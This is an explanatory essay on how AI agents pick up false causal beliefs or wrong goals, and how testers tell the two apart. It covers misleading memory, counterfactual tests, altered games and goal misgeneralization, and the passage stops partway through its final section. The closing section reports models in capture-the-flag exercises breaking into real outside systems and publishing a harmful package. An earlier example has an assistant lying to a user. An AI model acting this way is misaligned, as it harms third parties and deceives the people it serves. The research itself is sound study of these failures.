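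*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) measures how agents respond to misleading records. In a simulated household, for example, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success, but only 0.03 among tasks of the same type. Agents tended to visit the fridge early when they had to cool something, and they usually succeeded at those tasks. The researchers identified 21,972 misleading correlations like this in household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They put records of these correlations into four memory systems and asked the agents questions such as whether a task would succeed, given that the agent went to the fridge first.

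Memory made the agents more capable but also easier to mislead. Without memory, Qwen3.6-27B scored 51.9% on the ordinary household tasks and reasoned from a false rule in 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the kind of correlation. With AriGraph, a system that stores records as a network of linked facts, it scored 86.2% and reasoned from a false rule in 46% to 77% of cases. The agents did worst with correlations whose common cause was missing from the records. In the cache example, this would happen if the memory never mentioned the hour.

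The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the researchers planted the misleading records and the agent without memory never saw them. It is evidence that agents tend to believe such records, but it doesn't measure how many of them an ordinary memory contains. The explanation still applies to any memory that looks up records by similarity, since a misleading record can be as similar to the new task as a useful one. Retrieving fewer records would remove useful ones along with misleading ones. An agent that acts on a false rule can also reinforce it by writing a new record that repeats it.

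The same researchers developed a correction called CAMEL. It represents each record as a list of numbers and subtracts the average of the records written in the same situation, which removes much of what they share only because of that situation. When the agent looks up records, CAMEL gives a lower rank to those that seem relevant mainly because of their setting. It also stores records because they are new, whether or not the task succeeded. With a memory system called G-Memory and a Llama 4 model, accuracy on the household tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. Use of the planted false rules fell from 34–58% to 16–38%, so the agent still followed many of them.

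Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, studied how a few stored examples can mislead small models with three to eight billion parameters. In their math tests, the model had several solved problems in its memory and was given a new problem that shared a word or phrase with them but required different arithmetic. In one test, the stored problems all doubled a total on a Tuesday. The new problem also mentioned Tuesday, but included an instruction to ignore the doubling and give only the combined total. The correct answer was 61, but the model answered 122. In another test, the stored problems used the phrase "per dozen" and the new one used "for each dozen". The model reached the correct answer, 10, and then multiplied it by 12.

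After answering 122, the model wrote that the correct answer was 61. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory had given it a false belief, since it had the knowledge to answer correctly. But the model may instead have copied a procedure without believing that Tuesdays call for doubling. There is stronger evidence that the memory caused the error. When only the number of stored examples was varied on a similar problem whose answer was 50, the model was right with one to eight examples and answered 100 with twelve or more.

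The model's confidence was almost no help in detecting these errors. Given one case where the memory misled the model and one where it did not, the model's confidence identified the misled case about 53% of the time in the mathematical tests where the misleading word remained, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. A measure that Tran and colleagues developed from the network's internal activity identified it 79% of the time, but it requires access to that activity.

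### What to look for in an agent's log

The log of an agent's work usually records what it thought, what it did and what happened. For the cache agent, the relevant entries might look like this:

| Look for | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| A rival explanation | "The restart fixed the deployment." | "Either the restart helped or traffic had dropped." |
| A test that could have failed | Restarts the cache and deploys again | Deploys without a restart at the same hour |
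| A belief revised after the test | Succeeds without a restart, then plans the next restart | Removes the restart from its plan |

For the second row, it helps to write down what each explanation predicts before reading the result. If both predict success, as with 2, 4, 4 in the number game, repeating the step does not test which one is right. Recording a rival explanation in the log is not enough. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B without reasoning had to state two opposite rules at every turn, but its success rate fell from 33% to 10%.

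The more surprising a result is, the more the agent should revise its belief. The cache agent expects 58% of deployments to succeed without a restart, but the true figure in quiet hours is 90%. One success without a restart favors the true figure over the agent's by only 0.90 / 0.58, or about 1.6 to 1, so it is reasonable for the agent to want another trial. Nine successes in ten trials favor the true figure by about 12 to 1, and an agent that still restarts the cache after that is ignoring its own test. The agent may also explain the result away, as models did with contrary evidence in the 2026 incidents.

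If the agent has a memory, the log should also list the records it read before choosing an action. If those records are all successes, or all come from one kind of task, the agent could not have learned from them whether a step they share made any difference.

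## Testing an agent by changing its environment

An agent's log contains only the tests the agent chose to run. If the cache agent restarts the cache before every deployment, its log can't show what the agent would do if someone else had already restarted the cache. A tester can create that situation in a copy of the system. In a counterfactual test, the tester compares the agent's behavior in two situations that differ only in the suspected false cause.

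### Why held-out accuracy cannot replace such a test

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which they don't use for training. The cache agent would pass this check because the held-out records come from the same operators, who restarted the cache mostly in quiet hours in both sets of data.

Richens and Everitt point out that, without further assumptions, records can't even show which of two variables influences the other. If fever and infection occur together in a hospital's files, a model in which infection causes fever can get the same held-out score as one in which fever causes infection. But the two models make different predictions about infection in a patient whose fever a drug has just removed.

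The usual check for an agent trained by reward is to have it play more rounds of the game it trained on, but this check has the same weakness. Random variation between rounds helps only if it separates the true cause from the false one. In the game CoinRun, for example, every training level was different but the coin was always at the end, so playing more of these levels could not show whether an agent was going for the coin or just for the end of the level.

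### The test, step by step

1. List the candidate false causes. The checks on demonstrations, rewards and logs described earlier will supply most of them. For each candidate, write down what the agent should do if it relies on it and what it should do if it doesn't.
2. Build pairs of situations that differ in one candidate. For the cache agent, one version of the system's log could show that a colleague restarted the cache a minute ago, and the other that the colleague restarted a print server. The hour, the software and the length of the log stay the same. The print server is a placebo, which is useful because language models sometimes react to any mention of a change.
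3. Fix the measure in advance. Here it could be the share of runs in which the agent restarts the cache before its first attempt to deploy. A tester who reads the transcripts first will nearly always find something that differs between the two versions.
4. Run enough trials, and assign the versions at random.
5. Check that the change did not make the task harder. Otherwise, the agent may fail for lack of skill.
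6. Repeat the test on new tasks, with other software and differently worded logs, because the first result may depend on a detail of one log.

An agent that believes restarts work should restart the cache in the print-server version and deploy immediately in the other. An agent that knows restarts do nothing should deploy immediately in both. An agent that restarts the cache in both may be acting out of habit, or it may want restarts for their own sake. Yang and colleagues' comparison of tool calls with and without a cue is a good model for this paired test.

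### How many runs are enough

Language-model agents often act differently when they repeat the same task, so one run of each version shows very little. The number of runs depends on the two rates the tester wants to tell apart, p₁ and p₂. For two independent groups, each group needs about

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The significance level α is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and β is 1 minus the power. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

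Suppose the agent restarts the cache in 2% of runs when a colleague has just done so, and in 22% when the colleague restarted the print server. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.1716) / 0.20² ≈ 38

If the second rate is only 5%, the test needs many more runs:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.03² ≈ 585

A tester who runs each version 40 times will therefore find large effects and miss most small ones. For an action that could delete a customer's data, a rise from 2% to 5% may matter a great deal, so it is best to decide which difference matters before choosing the number of runs.

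The formula is an approximation that works poorly when an event is rare. At a rate of 2%, 38 runs contain fewer than one restart on average. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. With 38 runs per group, it would detect the first difference only about 70% of the time, and with 50 runs, about 84% of the time. Even if the agent never restarts the cache in 38 runs, its true restart rate could be as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

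Testing several candidates and repeating tasks both raise the number of runs needed. If none of ten candidates has any effect and the tester tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each at 0.5% corrects this, but the first example then needs 64 runs per group. Repeating tasks matters because runs on the same task tend to have similar results. If a group has eight tasks with five runs each, and the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.5, the 40 runs carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Running every task in both versions and comparing within tasks removes much of this problem.

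### Games that become easier

Studies of altered Atari games show why the fifth step matters. When an agent fails after a change, the new task may just be harder. One way to rule this out is to make the task easier. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory during play. They compared agents trained on the original game with agents trained on the changed one, and with a few human players who had practiced only the original.

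| Game and change | Agent on the original | Same agent after the change | Agent trained on the changed game | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars have one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1181 | 640, 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2312 | 456 | 2228 | 4592, 6149 |
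| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1838 | 0 | 0 | 2344, 12200 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 |

Pong is the clearest case. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. The agent had learned to position itself by the opponent's paddle. But the ball influences the paddle, and holding the paddle still does not stop the ball. With the opponent's paddle fixed, the agent went from winning easily to losing badly. An agent trained on the changed game scored 18.1, so the change had not made the game harder to learn. People also played about as well as before.

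The drop to zero in Kangaroo is weaker evidence of a false causal belief, because agents trained on the changed game also scored zero. In the original game, a player earns points by punching monkeys as well as by rescuing a young kangaroo. Without the monkeys, the agents had to reach the end of the level to score, which they had never learned to do, so they probably lacked skill. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent seems to have memorized a route through one maze, which is as much a missing skill as a false belief. People also did worse at one-armed boxing, so that change did not simplify the game for them. The human scores are rough, since some are averages of only three players.

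*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with about 130 people and 15 changed games. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15. Among agents that learned from the screen image, those trained with IMPALA held up best, but they lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15. Across a broader set of changes, IMPALA agents still scored above expert human level on average, so a high average score does not rule out reliance on false causes.

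Blüml and colleagues chose changes on which most agents did worse, so these figures do not estimate how often a simplification breaks an agent. The people played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played. This probably exaggerates their improvement. Neither point explains why the agents got so much worse at easier games.

Better inputs stopped agents from relying on some false causes. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image hardly reacted to color changes, but they still lost much of their performance when the objects behaved differently.

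### Saliency maps suggest what to test

For agents that see images, developers often use saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence the network's output, to look for candidates. A common way to make one is to blur or mask one small region at a time and measure how much the output changes. This intervenes on the picture rather than the game, and it may produce pictures the game could never show.

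*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. It found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 papers, and 40 of them proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three had additional experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were near the player. But moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed the highlighting.

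The third test found that the agent relied on a false cause. The saliency maps for Amidar often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it every few moments or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, with clear losses when the number jumped around, even though the displayed score has no bearing on which way to move. One possible reason is that Amidar plays out the same way each time, so the agent may have used the score to track its place in a memorized route. The maps correctly highlighted the score, but they hardly differed between the changes that reduced reward a little and those that reduced it a lot. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

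A saliency map can help with the first step of the test but cannot replace the other steps. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game, but they do not show that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) reports a similar limit in Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent attended to the same ghost as people did and then ran into it.

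Atrey and colleagues warn that changes to the game itself can also be "fat-hand" interventions, which alter more than the tester intended. For instance, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. In the cache test, the agent might also infer from an entry about a restart that a colleague is at work and watching. This is another reason to have the same colleague restart the print server in the other version.

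### Policies that people can read

Some policies are simple enough to inspect directly. A decision tree, for example, chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature of the situation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a way to train such trees by reinforcement learning and a case in which a failure was predicted by reading one. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024).

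The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and the agent solved the task consistently. But its policy, a decision tree, amounted to avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on its left. This made the agent follow the wall, which happened to lead to the goal in this layout. Marton concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task, and it did get stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Neural-network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen the problem by reading them. After retraining on randomized layouts, the agent solved the new layouts by identifying the goal and walking to it.

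This works only if the tree is the policy that runs. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its actions, but the tree may behave differently from the network. Marton measured the difference in reward between the trained policy and the readable tree in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The difference was 2.5 to 3.4 for trees fitted to a network, depending on tree size, and practically zero for trees trained directly.

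Directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough to read. They matched neural networks at balancing a pole, but in a simulated spacecraft landing they scored −57 while the network scored 241. Such trees also work much better on inputs with a modest number of meaningful features, such as the contents of nearby squares, than on images or text. For a language-model agent, changing the environment remains the more practical test.

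### What the theory guarantees

If an agent keeps performing well however a tester changes its environment, Richens and Everitt's theorem explains what follows about its causal model. The theorem uses regret, which is the average result of the best possible policy minus the average result of the agent's policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Here U is the utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects the utility directly but does not alter the rest of the environment, and that no single decision is best in every situation. The agent must also have low regret under a very wide set of shifts, including setting any variable to a fixed value, changing its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, and choosing between such interventions at random. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely balanced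 cases, the agent's choices under these shifts determine an approximately correct causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent has zero regret, the model is exact.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose 80% of the patients in a ward have an infection. A drug removes every patient's fever but doesn't affect the infection. An agent decides whether to give a patient antibiotics without examining the patient. It earns 1 if it treats an infected patient or leaves a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. The tester wants to find b, the infection rate the agent assumes after the drug is given. The true rate is still 80%, but an agent that believes fever causes infection might assume 60%.

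The tester now mixes two interventions. A share q of the patients come from this ward, and the rest come from a ward where an earlier treatment has removed every infection. The agent knows q. From its point of view, the chance that a patient is infected is q · b, so it should start treating patients once this exceeds one half. If it switches at q*, then

b = 0.5 / q*

The agent with the correct model switches at q* = 62.5%, because 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The agent with the false model switches at 83.3%. The tester can then repeat the procedure with patients who have been given a fever. If the agent still switches at the same point, its model has no arrow from fever to infection. The full procedure repeats this test for every variable in turn while fixing the others.

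A bound on the agent's regret limits how wrong its causal model can be. At q = 80%, the true chance of infection is 64%, but the agent with the false model still withholds treatment. It is right 36% of the time when it could be right 64% of the time, so its regret is 0.28. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.05 at any q must switch from withholding treatment to giving it at some q between 59.4% and 65.6%, so the infection rate recovered from its choices lies between 76% and 84%. Allowing twice as much regret roughly doubles the width of that range.

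A materially false model must therefore cause high regret under some shift in the set. An error that never changes which decision is best is not material and will not raise regret. For example, an agent could be wrong about a variable that makes results more erratic without changing their average.

The theorem does not specify which shift will expose the error. The two hospital agents differ only when q is between 62.5% and 83.3%. At 50% or 90% they make the same choice, and a tester who tried only those values would conclude that both were sound. The search also grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a tester can leave each of 20 yes-or-no variables alone, set it to yes or set it to no, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, not counting mixtures of them.

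*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) eases the restriction to agents that do not alter their environment by proving a corresponding result for agents that do, such as the cache agent. For such agents, Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities of events by offering the agent a choice between two goals and observing which one it pursues. They also prove that this method cannot work if the goals concern only the next step, even with a perfect agent. To choose well between such goals, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, so its choices do not reveal how likely that is. Tests should therefore include tasks with several steps.

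No real agent has passed every shift the theorem requires, and the Pong agent failed after a single change. Testers can only try a list of candidate changes, so they should start with changes to variables that always changed together in training and changes the agent is likely to meet in use. An agent that passes every test can still be wrong about something the list omits.

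## Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

A counterfactual test can show that an agent relies on a false cause without showing why. The agent may be wrong about what its actions do, or it may have a goal its developers did not intend, meaning that it adjusts its actions to bring about something else. People have the same difficulty explaining each other's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) asked people to explain why someone had gone to one donut shop and not another, without telling them what that person knew. Common answers were that the person preferred the shop or did not know the other one was open.

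### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its main example is the game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still navigated skillfully to the right end and mostly ignored the coin.

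The failure became much rarer when the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. This is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin still does well in the other 98%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can settle on a wrong goal if the situations that expose it are rare enough, but 2% was evidently not rare enough for that in CoinRun.

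In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues tried placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This is probably because cheese in a small region is never far from the corner, whereas a randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level.

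They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This choice is an error only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

In the last game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It may have wanted keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted to open chests and expected to find more of them.

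### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two ways to explain the path τ that an agent takes in a new situation. The first treats the agent as goal-directed. It considers many possible rewards R, asks how likely the path would be for an agent pursuing each one, and averages the answers using prior weights η:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

The second treats the agent as a device that follows a fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall", without aiming at anything:

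p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits its paths better on average than the second. If the second fits better, the agent has lost its competence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths they had generated on a small grid. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. It therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill, at least on a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments.

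The definition does not distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. In the grid test, the candidate explanations differ in which square the agent wants to reach, but in all of them the agent knows where things are. An agent that wants to reach the real goal but believes the goal is still in its old place would take the same path as one that wants to reach the old place, so the method would identify the old place as what it wants.

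One published case is labelled goal misgeneralization but looks more like a false belief. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays Minecraft and usually begins by chopping down the nearest tree. They kept a villager in brown clothes standing still under some leaves, and in roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death. They say it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, its goal was still to get wood, but it was wrong about what its punches would produce. When villagers were free to move, they ran away and the agent did not pursue them, as expected if it was looking for trees.

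### An agent that follows its partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody had deliberately set up. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its inputs included its past reward. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

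The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner too, kept collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It still got around the obstacles easily, so it had kept its skill. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck.

Shah and colleagues call the first failure goal misgeneralization because the agent could do the intended task but behaved as if its task were to follow the partner. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to desire it.

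But the agent may have wanted the reward and believed that its partner knew the way. The penalties should have undermined that belief but didn't, which is evidence of a wrong goal. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had shown it could learn from penalties. Its partner was never wrong in training, so it had no reason to learn that a penalty could mean the partner was wrong. One could test whether it can learn from penalties by leaving it alone with the spheres. If it changes course after a penalty when alone but not when with a partner, it can use the information and is ignoring it.

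### What would separate the two explanations

The CoinRun agent may have the goal of going right, or it may have the goal of getting the coin and a belief that the coin is to the right. Both explanations fit what the researchers observed, which is in the first two rows of this table.

| Situation | Wants to go right | Wants the coin and believes it is at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the coin at the right end | Goes right | Goes right |
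| Standard test, with the coin elsewhere | Goes right | Goes right, if it does not recognize the coin on the way |
| Coin in plain view, and the agent can recognize it | Goes right | Takes the coin |
| Agent already has the coin, and going right is dangerous | Goes right, unless the danger is too great | Stays where it is |
| Reliable signs that the coin is on the left | Goes right | Goes left |

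Ward and colleagues apply their account of intention to CoinRun and conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin, because placing a coin directly in front of it did not change its behavior. They add that such inferences assume that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. That assumption is in doubt here, because the network may not recognize a coin in the middle of a level. If it cannot, it could run past one even if its goal were to get coins.

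The test in the fourth row gives the agent a reason not to move right. Normally the game ends when the agent touches the coin, but a tester could hand over the coin at the start and let the level continue. An agent whose only goal is the coin would then gain nothing by going right, but it might wander there anyway without a deterrent. The deterrent must be something the agent already avoids, such as an enemy in the way. A new penalty for moving right would have no effect on a network that has stopped learning and does not receive its reward as input.

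Signs of the coin's position work only if there are enough of them to overcome the belief. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the coin is on the right, and that each sign independently points to the correct side 90% of the time. After k signs pointing left, the odds that the coin is on the right are

odds = 99 / 9^k

After one sign, the odds are still 11 to 1 in favor of the right, so the agent goes right. After two signs they are about 1.2 to 1, and only the third makes left more likely. A tester who stopped after one or two signs would mistake a firm belief for a goal. Adding a danger on the right makes the test more sensitive. If the danger halves the agent's chance of reaching the coin, the agent should turn left as soon as the odds fall below 2 to 1, which happens after the second sign.

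The test works only if the agent understands the signs. The CoinRun network does not, and teaching it to read them with coins in various places would also teach it that coins are not always on the right. The test is much more practical for a language-model agent, which can already read.

A tester can also give the agent a chance to check where the coin is. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) uses the example of a hungry student who walks around a wall to see which food truck is parked behind it. An observer can infer from this detour that the student does not know which truck is there and would rather not eat at the one already in view. Similarly, an agent that makes a detour to look for the coin very probably wants it. The tester learns little if the agent makes no detour, because an agent that wants the coin but is certain of its position would not look either.

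In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right (n = 114). An agent that expected the coin next to the wall would have had a reason to stop there or turn back when it found none, so this is evidence against that belief. But the agent could also have believed that the coin was farther to the right. One can nearly always explain a single result by attributing a different belief to the agent, so it takes several different tests to make such explanations implausible.

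### Looking inside the network

If behavior doesn't show whether an agent has a false belief or a wrong goal, examining its network may help. For CoinRun, the evidence suggests that the agent has little or no concept of a coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it was probably touching coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

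In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to decide when the same kind of agent should hand control to an expert. When this network received the game screen as input, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and in none without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The features therefore seem to contain no usable information about the coin, although one network's failure to find such information doesn't prove it is absent.

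Trinh and colleagues also noticed that the agent was least certain which action to take at the far right wall. They suggest the agent may realize there that the coin is missing. That would support the belief explanation, but it fits badly with their finding about the features. A simpler possibility is that every successful training level ended at that point, so the network never learned what to do next.

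In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes and was trained with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. They found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track where the cheese is. In 200 mazes, they replaced these values with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing one of 32,768 values was often enough to send the mouse to a spot the researchers had chosen.

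This network has information about the cheese's position and uses it, yet in some mazes it goes to the corner, so ignorance of where the cheese is cannot be the whole explanation. Whether it goes to the cheese depends partly on distance. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances. It could still have a false belief about whether the cheese or the corner produces the reward.

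*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to a language-model agent on a grid. It uses the model's internal activity to infer where the model believes it and the goal are, then compares the agent's moves with both this internal map and the real one. A move that is wrong on the real map but right on the internal one points to a false belief.

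### What behavior alone can establish

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer infer the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

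Bellot and colleagues prove how far behavior in a known environment limits what an agent might do in a new one. In their example of the two treatments, 40 of every 100 ordinary patients already have the blood pressure at which a second drug would hold everyone. Treatment A helps all 40 of them and treatment B helps 20, and the AI knows this. The other 60 normally have a different blood pressure, so the AI's record does not determine what it expects for them once they take the drug. Its internal model may predict that A would help none of the 60 and B all of them. The smallest advantage of A that is consistent with the record is then

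0.40 − (0.20 + 0.60) = −0.40

At the other extreme, A helps all of the 60 and B helps none, which gives A an advantage of 0.80. Because the range from −0.40 to 0.80 includes zero, an observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, even if the AI has made no mistakes so far and always picks what it considers best.

The range shrinks if the new condition was already common. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients had the required blood pressure and the treatments helped the same proportions of them. A would then help at least 80 patients. B would help at most 60, made up of 40 with the required blood pressure and all 20 without it, so the AI would have to choose A. In CoinRun, no training level had a coin in the middle, so by the same reasoning the agent's perfect training record did not rule out any behavior in such a level. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns only that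 something has changed, and not how, its earlier behavior does not rule out any decision.

All this assumes that the observer knows what the AI wants. If the AI has its own idea of health, the range widens. Suppose the AI counts as healthy at least 90% of the cases that the observer does. By the AI's standard, A may help as few as 36 patients in 100 and B may help all 100, so A's advantage could be anywhere between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards relate, A's advantage could be anything from −1 to 1. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range again, which is the principle behind Richens and Everitt's theorem. But the observer still needs some independent evidence about the AI's goal to interpret what it does.

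### Does the question make sense for a simple network?

A network like the CoinRun agent may not have beliefs and goals that can be told apart. It has no memory, so each action depends only on the current screen. Training adjusted a single set of weights, with no part reserved for goals or for beliefs.

Training does keep two parts of the agent separate, but they learned different things. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images and found that its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the experiment with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so it is not clear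 which of these is the agent's goal.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a behavioral criterion of belief. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. If the agent acts the same either way, its behavior does not reveal any belief on the matter. The CoinRun agent acts nearly the same wherever the coin is, so by this criterion, too, we cannot say that it believes the coin is on the right.

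People usually defend such words by saying that they help predict behavior. *Trilemma* (2026) argues that attributing a goal to an agent from the first half of a run makes the second half much easier to forecast, and that this doesn't require claiming that the agent has mental states like a person's. "Wants to go right" passes this test for the CoinRun agent because it correctly predicts that the agent will go through the wall. Also attributing to the agent a desire for the coin and a belief about the coin's position doesn't predict any further behavior that anyone has observed.

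New information can correct an agent's false belief but not its wrong goal, so the distinction helps predict what an agent that can take in such information will do. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when they always met in restaurants. If it wants to arrange what Alice prefers and believes she prefers restaurants, it will switch to video calls once she says she prefers them. If its goal is to book restaurants, it can know that she prefers video calls and still try to talk her into dinner. In their imagined dialogue, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. In this case, better information makes the agent more dangerous, because it knows what it has to argue against.

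So it is worth asking whether an agent has a false belief or a wrong goal to the extent that the agent uses information. Nobody can tell the CoinRun network anything, so the remedy is further training under either description. With a language-model agent, it makes sense to try giving it information first, since that takes minutes. The operators of the cache agent could show it the success rates for quiet and busy hours separately, check that it can work out from them that a restart has no effect, and then give it new deployments.

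If the agent stops restarting the cache, it most likely had a false belief. If it continues, it may want restarts for their own sake, but it may also have dismissed the figures or be repeating a habit that its beliefs do not control. Asking it to predict the success rate with and without a restart helps to narrow down the explanation. An agent that still predicts 82% and 58% has not accepted the correction, while one that predicts equal rates and restarts the cache anyway has some other reason, provided that it acts on the predictions it states.

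## Finding out whether an agent believes what it says

An agent's stated expectations help explain its behavior only if it acts on them. In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems while stating that the systems were simulated or part of an exercise. Their developer, Anthropic, at first accepted these statements as a fair account of what the models believed, but no longer did six weeks later, after a series of experiments on the models.

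### Four incidents and two explanations

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a piece of secret information, the "flag". According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it to them. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
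- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test system shut the target down on schedule. It searched for the flag elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system.
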